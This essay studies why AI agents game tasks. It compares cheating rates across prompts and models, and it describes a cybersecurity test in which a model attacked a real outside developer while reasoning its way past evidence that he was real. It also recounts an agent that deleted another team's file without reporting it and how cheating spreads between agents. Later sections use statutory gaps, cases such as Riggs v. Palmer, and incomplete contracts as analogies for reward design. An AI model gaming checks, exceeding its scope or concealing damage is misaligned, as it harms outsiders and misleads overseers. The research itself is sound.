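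*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, in which 22 models attempted 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark under three different prompts, and all 1,518 runs were audited. One prompt told models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. A stricter prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so on average the wording accounted for about three quarters of the cheating. But eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when given instructions against it. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

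Instructions this specific are more useful for diagnosis than for prevention. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could name the exploit in the prompt because they knew which one they were measuring. They point out that someone deploying a model would not know every possible exploit, so such instructions would probably work less well in practice.

### Ambiguous tasks

If a prompt doesn't cover an action, it may be unclear whether the action is cheating. Roth and colleagues studied this with text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word. They gave models access to files, planted the answer in one of them, and planted a bug in the game's source code. A program recorded each time a model used the answer or the bug.

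Roth and colleagues kept the prompts ambiguous on purpose, because an ordinary task description cannot list everything that is permitted or forbidden. The Wordle prompt does not prohibit reading other files, so the model has to infer whether it may. They accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity.

The bug is less ambiguous because the rules ask for five letters, while the game accepts shorter guesses and fills in the missing letters from the secret word. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up on this trick because it broke the rules, but went on looking for where the game stored the answer, an exploit the rules didn't mention.

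If ambiguity were the main cause, models should have cheated more by reading the answer file than by using bugs, since most of the bugs involve breaking a rule of the game. Instead, the average rates across 12 models were 12.7% for answer files and 34.8% for bugs. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of games and some of the bugs were easy to find.

Roth and colleagues also compared three wordings of the instructions, using five models and three games. In the first they told the model only to win, in the second they also told it to follow the rules, and in the third they explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Cheating fell at each step but did not disappear. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, though two models cheated less. Making the puzzles harder generally increased cheating.

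### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

Researchers set up the opportunities to cheat in these experiments, but a more serious case arose by accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests gave models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and referred to such people as "personas". AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

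Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary and separately asked it about the developer and the scope of the exercise.

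With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Its behavior changed only when the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, after which it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Adding the instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which suggests a gap in the text. Yet even without the instruction, the model stated everything in it when asked, so a cooperative reader would have worked out the missing rule from the facts. The exercise did list forbidden targets, but as Järviniemi and colleagues remark, nobody would expect such a list to name an unrelated developer. The three remaining attacks are harder to blame on the text, though the researchers note that such a rule would often appear in the user's or system's instructions rather than in a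 summary.

When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the developer was simulated. The most common was that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive is completing the assigned task.

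Other models showed a similar inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When asked simply whether the developer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it was more aware that it might be in a test.

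In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Six other models did so in between 0% and 8% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

The original incident matters partly because earlier evidence came from artificial settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking only "weakly plausible", partly because nobody had confirmed that it emerged under natural conditions. AISI's July test was also artificial, but its designers were measuring skill and had not set out to tempt the model into attacking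 outsiders.

### Same instructions, different rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. The rates come from the reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and give the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In the table, the Gemini 4 Neon figure comes from Gray Swan and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

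| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest on the same set of scenarios, so the wording of the tasks cannot explain the difference. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A careful agent would avoid this damage whether the person who wrote the request forgot about other teams or assumed that "free up space" covered only files nobody needed.

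A model that rarely misbehaves in tests may not behave as well elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders less often but were also more likely to recognise alignment tests. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the models recognising the tests.

Seeing other agents cheat can also lead a model to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

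Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheats when they were labelled as accepted, possibly because the label filled a gap in the instructions by showing what the user tolerates. But most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, which this does not explain.

### Motivation or an earlier mistake

These results may mean that the models understand what users want but give it too little weight. METR favours this explanation for o3, writing that such models "seem misaligned with the user's goals". Anthropic reviewed separate incidents involving its own models and found biased reasoning about whether the models were on the real internet, as well as "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If the problem is the models' motivation, describing the task better would not fix it.

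That conclusion is too strong for many of the cases. Instructions almost eliminated false sales, removed about three quarters of the cheating in Kouremetis's study, and stopped most of the replayed attacks. A model can be poorly motivated and still obey an explicit rule. But whoever writes the rules then has to foresee every case that needs one, which is the same difficulty that led to the failures.

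Alternatively, the mistake may have been in an earlier specification, the reward used to train the model. METR points out that its tasks probably resemble the exercises on which developers train models to get high scores more than the training to follow instructions. If those exercises sometimes rewarded cheating, a model could learn to cheat on them and then also cheat on new tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with rewards on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of specification gaming in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. Many of the training exercises involved code, and the average increase across models was 301% in coding settings, compared with 43% in other settings.

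On this reading, the relevant author is the model's developer, who can make the same two mistakes. A developer who rewards programs for passing tests may wrongly expect only correct programs to pass, which is misjudged coverage. A developer who rewards finished tasks may never consider how the model's work affects outsiders, which is an omitted value. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish a task, true or not. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

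The two readings are compatible, since a flawed reward could have produced the poor motivation, but they differ in who can fix the problem. A user can only rewrite the prompt, while a developer can correct the reward or train the model on the reasons behind its rules.

The evidence that a flawed training reward causes models to game tasks is strongest in coding, but it is incomplete even there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. If the style of reasoning is responsible, a flawless reward might have led to the same behaviour. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same exercises and closing the loopholes for only one. If both copies then cheated equally often, the loopholes would not be the cause.

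## How lawyers classify and repair gaps in statutes

Legislators cannot foresee every case either, and courts have long dealt with statutes that produce bad results when applied as written. Lawyers have names for several kinds of gap in a statute and rules about who may fill them.

### Hart's two handicaps

The best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but people may disagree about bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates. A general word like "vehicle" has familiar cases that nobody disputes, and other cases that share only some features with the familiar ones. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart calls this open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Guidelines for interpretation can reduce doubt about the disputed cases but not remove it, because the guidelines also consist of general words.

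Hart did not think more detailed wording could solve the problem, because rule-makers have two handicaps. The first is relative ignorance of fact, because nobody can know all the combinations of circumstances the future may bring. The second is relative indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they decided that a quiet park was worth excluding them. According to Hart, they had not settled whether to give up a little of that quiet for a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they had not anticipated the question. When a child turns up with one, somebody has to settle it, and in doing so makes the aim more definite and decides what "vehicle" means in this rule.

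In Hart's account, indeterminacy of aim follows from ignorance of fact. In terms of the three sets, the rule-makers had neither a prediction (P) nor a wish (I) about toy cars. They cared about quiet and presumably about children, so they did not lack a value, but their aim was unsettled because they had never weighed the two against each other in a case like this.

But people can have a settled view of a case they didn't foresee. Hart himself observes that some acts, such as killing, matter so much that few circumstances change how people regard them. Legislators who had never heard of a certain poison would still have wanted their law against murder to cover it. An aim seems to be unsettled only when it conflicts with some other interest in the unforeseen case and the author has never had to choose between them.

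Legislators who expect many such conflicts can arrange for someone to decide them later, and Hart describes two ways to do this. A legislature can require firms to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and have an administrative body write specific rules after studying the industry. Or it can require people to take reasonable care and let courts judge whether they did, although some people will then learn what the law required only after breaking it. Hart objects to the alternative, fixing the meaning of every term in advance, because it settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

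### Fuller and Dworkin

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) replied to an earlier version of Hart's argument that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases. Fuller argued that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. People know at once that a noisy car must stay out of the park because this would be true whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians. He then asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is certainly a truck, but it would not make noise or run anyone over.

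Fuller's other example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and snoring gently while he waited for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law.

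It is clear enough here that the legislators wanted to stop people from using the station as a bedroom. They misjudged what the word "sleep" would cover, since it includes the dozing passenger and leaves out the man with the blanket. So Fuller is right that an unforeseen case can have a settled answer. Knowing the rule's purpose helps less with the toy car, because everyone agrees that the rule is meant to keep the park quiet but they disagree about how much quiet to give up.

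Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that the law contains principles as well as rules, so a judge who runs out of rules must work out which answer the principles best support rather than make new law. Flores (2011), in *H. L. A. Hart's Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered*, raises the related objection that open-textured language in a statute does not necessarily make the law open-textured, because lawyers can draw on more than the statute's words.

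If Dworkin is right, the law may already contain an answer about the toy car. But that answer would come from the legal system as a whole, and the people who wrote the park rule would still have had no view. Designers can also leave an aim unsettled when they write a reward function, and a reward function usually comes with no body of principles to settle it.

### Three kinds of gap

The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin define a normative gap as a case to which a legal system gives no solution, as Rodríguez (1999) explains in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*. In their example, from the Argentine Civil Code, someone in possession of another person's land transfers it to a third person, and the owner wants it back. The owner's right to recover it depended on whether the person transferring the land acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and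 whether the recipient paid, which makes eight possible combinations. The Code gave no answer for the one in which both acted in good faith and the recipient paid.

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen denied that such gaps exist, arguing that the law permits whatever it does not forbid. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permits" can mean either that some rule allows the act or only that no rule forbids it. In the second sense, Kelsen's principle is true of every legal system, but it fills no gaps because it only repeats that no rule forbids the act.

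A reward function has no normative gaps, because it gives every case a number. But a score of zero can be ambiguous in the same way. The designer may have decided that a broken vase does not matter, or may never have thought about vases, and an optimiser treats the two zeros alike.

The second kind, the axiological gap, is a case that does have a solution, but a bad one, because the lawmakers ignored a property that should have made a difference. The definition relies on two further terms:

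- The relevance thesis of a legal system identifies the properties that do make a difference in it. A property makes a difference if two cases that are otherwise identical get different legal treatment depending on whether they have it.
- The relevance hypothesis identifies the properties that ought to make a difference.

An axiological gap exists where a property belongs to the relevance hypothesis but not to the relevance thesis. If lawmakers considered every property they should have and still chose an unjust solution, Alchourrón and Bulygin call the law defective but do not say it has a gap. Pan and colleagues' misweighted rewards were defective in the same way.

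Alchourrón and Bulygin's example of an axiological gap is a German case from 1927. The Penal Code punished abortion regardless of the reason. A doctor had performed one to save the life of a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The courts acquitted the doctor. They said the Code had a gap, and filled it by extending its article on necessity, which excused people who acted to avert a present danger to themselves or a relative. Alchourrón and Bulygin object that the Code already gave a clear answer, which the courts thought unjust because it ignored the danger to the woman.

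The third kind concerns doubt about whether a term applies. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) describes how Alchourrón and Bulygin separate two sources of such doubt. In a gap of knowledge, facts are missing, so courts adopt presumptions. In a gap of recognition, the facts may be known but the term is too vague to classify them, so someone has to redefine it. The toy car falls into a gap of recognition if people know its size, speed and noise but still cannot agree whether it is a vehicle.

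### Axiological gaps and omitted values

An axiological gap can result from misjudged coverage just as easily as from an omitted value, though it sounds like the latter because both involve a property that nobody took into account. A law in medieval Bologna severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. According to an old story that Rodríguez takes from the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, a surgeon opened the veins of someone who had collapsed in the street, and the law was held not to apply. The missing property is medical purpose, so this is an axiological gap. Yet if someone had described the surgeon to the lawmakers during drafting, they would surely have said at once that they did not mean him. Under the drafting test, they had misjudged what "draws blood" would cover.

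The definition cannot separate the two failures because it compares what the law covers (E) with what it ought to cover (I) and leaves out what the lawmakers predicted (P).

Alchourrón and Bulygin do refer to the lawmakers' thinking when they explain why they chose the word "gap", saying that the lawmakers did not think of the property and would have given a different solution if they had. Rodríguez points out that this counterfactual is very hard to prove, which jurists sometimes exploit by attributing their own preferred solution to the lawmakers. He therefore separates two claims that people make when they say a law has a gap. In one, they criticise the law by their own values. In the other, they try to reconstruct the lawmakers' values from the other rules the lawmakers enacted.

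In the 1927 case, the evidence from other rules is mixed. The Penal Code's article on necessity shows that its drafters thought saving a life could excuse a crime. But they limited the excuse to people protecting themselves or their relatives, which suggests that they had considered rescuers of strangers and decided to exclude them. If so, they foresaw and accepted convictions like the doctor's, however unjust his seemed in 1927.

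Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, has a more basic objection, which is that the type of gap depends on how someone reads the text. One of his examples is a constitution under which the president may veto laws. Read literally, this covers every law, including amendments to the constitution. But a jurist might argue as follows:

1. In this system the president is a neutral guardian of the constitution, so the veto exists to stop unconstitutional laws.
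2. An amendment changes the constitution, so its content cannot be unconstitutional.
3. The veto clause therefore covers only ordinary laws.
4. The constitution does not mention vetoes of amendments, so there is a gap.
5. Since the president has only the powers listed, the president may not veto amendments.

The jurist presents this as a normative gap, but on a literal reading, the constitution already had an answer, and the gap is at most axiological. Guastini adds that people who find a gap in the law nearly always call it normative, because that makes it sound like an objective defect rather than a disagreement about values. He also doubts that anyone can discover what a legislature intended, since nobody has access to a lawmaker's mind and a legislature has many members.

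Investigators have the same problem with faulty reward functions. Guastini's conclusion is too pessimistic for authors who write alone or record what they expect. For a legislature, though, P may not be a single set, because some members may have foreseen a case that others did not, and many may have voted for the text without reading it closely.

### Analogy and teleological reduction

German lawyers repair different kinds of gap in different ways. Zimmermann (2022) explains in *Legal Methodology in Germany* that a German court is interpreting a statute as long as it keeps to the possible meanings of the words. A court that goes further is developing the law and usually needs to show that the statute has a gap, meaning that it is unintentionally incomplete. English and French lawyers, and the European Court of Justice, treat both activities as interpretation.

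A gap is open if the statute has no rule for the case. The court fills it by analogy, applying a rule written for similar cases. A gap is concealed if the statute has a rule that covers the case but lacks an exception it should have. The court then uses teleological reduction, which narrows the rule to fit its purpose. In Fuller's example, where sleeping in the station is an offence, a German judge might use teleological reduction to exempt the dozing passenger, but could not use analogy to punish the man with the blanket, because German criminal law does not allow punishment by analogy.

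This looks like a system that matches the repair to the cause of the failure. One way to check is to take a single rule and vary both the direction of the error and the mistake behind it. Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, discusses a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". It is over-inclusive if it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive if it lets in bears and pigs. The owner could have made either mistake in either direction:

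| Problem | If the owner misjudged coverage | If the owner omitted a value | German repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule excludes guide dogs | Pictured only pets | Expected to exclude guide dogs, but never considered that blind customers would have to stay away | Teleological reduction |
| The rule admits pigs | Assumed nobody would bring any animal but a dog | Knew pigs could come in, but thought only about barking and overlooked hygiene | Analogy |

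Lawyers use analogy when a rule covers too little and teleological reduction when it covers too much, whether the drafters omitted a value or misjudged what the rule would cover.

Whether the law covers too much or too little can depend on which rule the court looks at. In the 1927 case, the ban on abortion covered too much, so the courts could have narrowed it by teleological reduction. But the excuse of necessity covered too little, and the courts extended that instead. Either repair would have acquitted the doctor.

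Another part of the German system relates more closely to the cause of a gap. Zimmermann describes two levels at which courts develop the law. At the first, a court fills a gap using the values and objectives already expressed in the statute. At the second, it goes beyond the statute and relies on principles underlying the legal system as a whole. Courts can often correct misjudged coverage at the first level, because the statute's purpose shows which cases it should have covered. They may need the second to supply an omitted value. If the dog rule exists to prevent barking, that purpose gives no reason to exclude a quiet pig, so a judge who wants to exclude the pig for hygiene must find support for that concern outside the rule. The match between the levels and the two failures is only approximate, and Zimmermann notes that the boundary between the levels blurs in practice.

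The requirement that a gap be unintended also relates to cause, since it rules out matters the legislature left open on purpose. Flores reports that Kelsen recognised both intended and unintended indeterminacy. In one of Kelsen's examples, an official orders a subordinate to arrest someone, and the subordinate has to decide when, where and how. The order needs no repair if the subordinate was meant to make those choices.

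Courts must sometimes decide cases with hardly any statute to work from. Germany's Federal Labour Court had to develop most of the country's law on industrial disputes because the legislature had not regulated them and judges may not refuse to decide a case.

### Why a bad fit may not need a repair

A rule can cover the wrong cases without anyone having made a mistake, because legislators may foresee the errors and accept them. When they set the minimum driving age at sixteen, Schauer writes, they know that the rule will exclude some people who would drive responsibly and admit others who will not.

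For Schauer, a rule in the full sense gives officials a reason to follow it even where it fits badly. If police officers could let a careful fifteen-year-old drive whenever that seemed sensible, the minimum driving age would be only a rule of thumb. He also describes a middle position, in which officials make the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule as one consideration.

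For Schauer, the main benefit of rules is that they allocate power. An officer who may fine anyone driving above 55 miles an hour decides how fast the car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or who deserves an exemption. Repairing the rule in a hard case therefore transfers some power from whoever wrote it to whoever applies it.

Schauer notes that narrowing a rule seems to transfer less power than extending it. Admitting a guide dog despite the rule, for example, seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the rule to keep out pigs. He warns that this impression depends on assuming that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it, and on how strongly readers should presume that a legislature meant to leave out whatever it did not mention.

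The following cases reached a court or a legislature because somebody disputed the result, so they are weak evidence of how often statutes fail. In a 2008 article on the debate between Hart and Fuller, Schauer recalls Karl Llewellyn's remark that litigated cases are no more typical of ordinary disputes than "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is of normal life.

### Riggs v. Palmer

In 1880 Francis Palmer, a New York farmer, made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. He later showed some intention of changing the will. In 1882 Elmer, who was sixteen and knew its terms, poisoned his grandfather. The daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting, and in 1889 the state's highest court ruled for them.

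Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority in the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*, accepts that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave Elmer the property. He then applies something close to the drafting test. He quotes an old guideline that judges should imagine the lawmaker present, ask whether he meant to include the case, and give the answer that an upright and reasonable man would have given. Earl writes that if a murdering heir had been "present to their minds", the lawmakers would undoubtedly have provided for the case if they had thought it necessary. He also cites the Bologna law, but his version has a barber instead of a surgeon.

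On this reasoning the lawmakers misjudged coverage. They expected the statutes to pass property to the people the deceased had wanted to have it, but the wording also covered an heir who killed to prevent a change of mind. It would be strange to call this an omitted value, since the lawmakers already knew that murder was wrong.

But Earl gives a second account that does not fit well with the first. He says this is "not a casus omissus" (a case the law failed to provide for). New York's lawmakers knew that civil-law countries had rules against inheriting from one's victim. They evidently enacted no such rule because they thought common-law maxims, such as the one against profiting from one's own wrong, already covered the case. If so, they had foreseen the problem and relied on another part of the law to deal with it, and the court was applying the law as they expected. Dworkin made *Riggs*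 one of his main examples because the court treated a principle as law that could override the wording of a statute.

The grandfather's will was also a specification. The referee who heard the evidence found that he would presumably have changed it had he known of Elmer's plan. Judge John Gray, who dissented, was willing to concede this completely, but he disagreed about who could act on it. The legislature had listed the ways of revoking or altering a will, which did not include murder, and had provided that no will could be revoked "otherwise". Gray cited an 1820 Kentucky case in which the person who stood to benefit had snatched the will away and kept it by force, and the court had still refused to treat an intention to revoke the will as a revocation. Gray thought the principles behind the majority's decision were good reasons for the legislature to pass a new law, and that depriving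 Elmer of the property would add to the punishment he had already received.

The judges therefore disagreed far more about who could make the repair than about what had gone wrong. On the penalty, Earl replied that the court was only refusing to let Elmer gain property through his crime, not taking anything that belonged to him.

Other courts were slow to accept this. In *Deem v. Millikin* (1892), the Ohio Circuit Court described *Riggs* as a case in which judges added conditions to a statute to avoid results they believed the legislature's conscience would reject. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, the historian William Meyer found that most American courts at first rejected the decision because they were concerned about judicial overreach. Meyer also suggests that the majority acted out of moral outrage, since Elmer had served only four years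 for the murder. Rodríguez warns of this possibility, that judges will attribute their own values to the legislature. Here the two sets of values were probably the same, which may be why the decision later became widely accepted.

### McBoyle v. United States

A 1919 federal law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. It defined "motor vehicle" to include automobiles, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that an aeroplane serves the same general purpose as a car or truck.

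The Supreme Court reversed it in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can include aircraft, but wrote that in everyday speech the word calls up a picture of something moving on land, and that the statute's examples fit this picture. Airplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates.

Members of Congress therefore knew that aeroplanes existed, unlike the park's rule-makers, who did not know about a future toy. Congress apparently did not think of aeroplanes. The most likely diagnosis is misjudged coverage. Congress wanted to stop thieves from moving stolen vehicles between states, and a member who had heard about a stolen aeroplane while drafting would probably have asked for wider wording. But Congress may have been concerned only about cars, in which case the law covered what it was meant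 to cover.

Holmes did not need to choose, because he wrote that courts should not extend the statute "upon the speculation that, if the legislature had thought of it", it would probably have used broader words. Earl had relied on the same kind of counterfactual in *Riggs*. Holmes rejected it because the statute was criminal. He admitted that thieves are unlikely to read the statute carefully first, but he thought people should have fair warning, in language they understand, of what the law will punish.

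The German ban on punishment by analogy has the same effect. Under both rules, who may repair a gap depends on whom the repair would harm, not on why the legislature failed to cover the case. The German courts of 1927 could extend a criminal provision because the extension helped the accused.

Congress made the repair itself with *An Act To amend the Act of October 29, 1919* (1945), which added aircraft and defined them as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight in the air. The phrase is an attempt to deal with Hart's first handicap by covering machines that nobody had yet imagined. The definition also reopens the problem of the toy car, because a kite is a contrivance for flight, and Congress presumably had no settled view on whether the law should cover taking a stolen kite across state lines.

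### The European ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, did not list them among its prohibited practices. EU lawmakers added a ban through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply.

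The original Act did require people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the images are artificial. A fake nude with a clear label would have met that requirement and still humiliated the person in it. If the drafters expected disclosure to deal with the harm, they misjudged what it would achieve. If they thought of deepfakes only as a way to deceive people, they omitted the victim's dignity and privacy. Or they may have known about the apps and deliberately left them to the criminal law of the member states. The text of the Act and the amendment that repaired it are the same in all three cases.

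A court could hardly have made this repair, because the Act's prohibitions carry heavy fines and adding a new one by analogy would raise the objection Holmes made in *McBoyle*. The legislature could give the fair warning he asked for by delaying the ban until 2 December, more than four months after the amendment entered into force.

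## Why contracts are incomplete and how courts and parties respond

Contracts leave a great deal out, but their gaps are easier to repair than those in a statute because the parties write rules only for each other and can change them by agreement. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses what economists and lawyers have learned about these gaps to study faulty reward functions.

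Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from an ideal, the complete contingent contract. This is an enforceable agreement that fixes what an agent, such as an employee, receives for every action in every possible state of the world. If an employer could write one, the employee would always have a reason to do what the employer wants. Real contracts are incomplete, including some that look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither party means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Both would presumably say so at once if anyone asked, so this is a case of misjudged coverage.

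### Nine reasons for gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list nine reasons why contracts are incomplete and suggest parallels in reward design. The last column of this table sorts the reasons by the kind of failure they involve.

| Why the contract has a gap | Parallel in reward design | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters did not think of every circumstance | The designers did not think of every case | Either |
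| More thinking and drafting would cost too much | The designers stop looking for cases, or stop coding them | Mostly neither |
| The term would cost too much to enforce | Engineering limits which rewards designers can use | Neither |
| Nobody can describe or verify the condition | No known technique can learn the reward | Neither |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward | Neither |
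| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | A third party will complete the reward | Neither |
| One party hides what it knows | An advanced system might hide information to keep its present reward | Neither, for the party that hides it |
| The parties want to avoid a wasteful search for advantages | No close parallel | Neither |
| Leaving the term out improves behaviour that no term can control | The designers hide some information from the learner | Neither |

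Only the first reason is plainly a mistake, and it can be a mistake of either kind. The second is partly a choice and partly a mistake, because people who decide to stop thinking accept the risk of both kinds without knowing which they have made. The other seven are not mistakes by the party that chooses the gap, though when one party hides a fact, the other may still have overlooked it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not estimate how often each reason applies, so seven of the nine reasons need not account for seven-ninths of the gaps. But the list does show that a missing term is poor evidence of a mistake. Parties who plan to renegotiate, for example, may still be waiting for the information they need to settle on a view.

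Machine learning has a real example of the last row. Designers with plenty of simulated data but little real data sometimes hide from a system whether its input is simulated or real. The system then can't rely on quirks of the simulation, and it performs better on the real data.

### Contracts for events that nobody can describe

Nobody can write a contract term for an event they have not imagined, but Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this need not leave the parties worse off. People care about events because of what they gain or lose from them. If the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and the probabilities, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and add the physical details once they know them.

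Suppose a factory will need a new machine next year, but neither it nor the seller can yet say what kind. The right machine will be worth $100,000 to the factory and cost $60,000 to make, and any other will be worthless. They agree that the seller will propose a machine next year, and that the factory will either accept it for just under $100,000 or reject it and pay nothing. The factory would reject a useless machine, so the seller proposes the right one. This gives the seller almost all of the $40,000 gain, so the seller pays the factory $20,000 on signing to split it.

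The contract protects the factory against both failures. The factory does not have to predict which machines a description would cover, and if it forgot to ask for a quiet machine, it can still reject a noisy one, provided it notices the noise before accepting. The people who judged the robot claw also judged it after it had acted, but they approved grasps that only looked real.

For more complicated deals, Maskin and Tirole design a procedure in which one party reports which actions are possible and what each is worth to both parties. The other party can challenge the report, and fines punish false reports and false challenges. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, such procedures do as well as a contract written by people who could describe every event in advance. Both parties must know the facts by the time of the report, and a court must be able to check whether an action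 is possible.

The ideal contract must also treat two events alike if they differ only in ways that affect nobody's payoff. Maskin and Tirole break this condition with the example of a worker who produces a blue widget if he works hard and a red one if he doesn't. The buyer does not care about the colour, but a contract that pays only for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. If nobody foresaw the colours, nobody can write that contract, and a procedure based on payoffs cannot replace it. The parties can therefore wait to describe what they value, but they must describe a proxy in advance.

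The main reply to Maskin and Tirole is that parties often cannot commit not to renegotiate, an argument Schmitz (2005) attributes to supporters of the incomplete-contract approach. The factory could reject the right machine and then offer $80,000 for it. The seller would rather make $20,000 than nothing, so the threat of rejection no longer protects the agreed price. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) answered Maskin and Tirole directly with a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation.

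Maskin and Tirole had anticipated the objection. They suggest deterring the parties from signing a second contract with a clause that lets either one collect a large penalty by revealing it. They also prove that their result can survive renegotiation if the parties dislike risk and fines can be large, and Maskin defends this point again in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002). But Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common and important in practice, and that explaining simple contracts may require a theory of people who are not fully rational.

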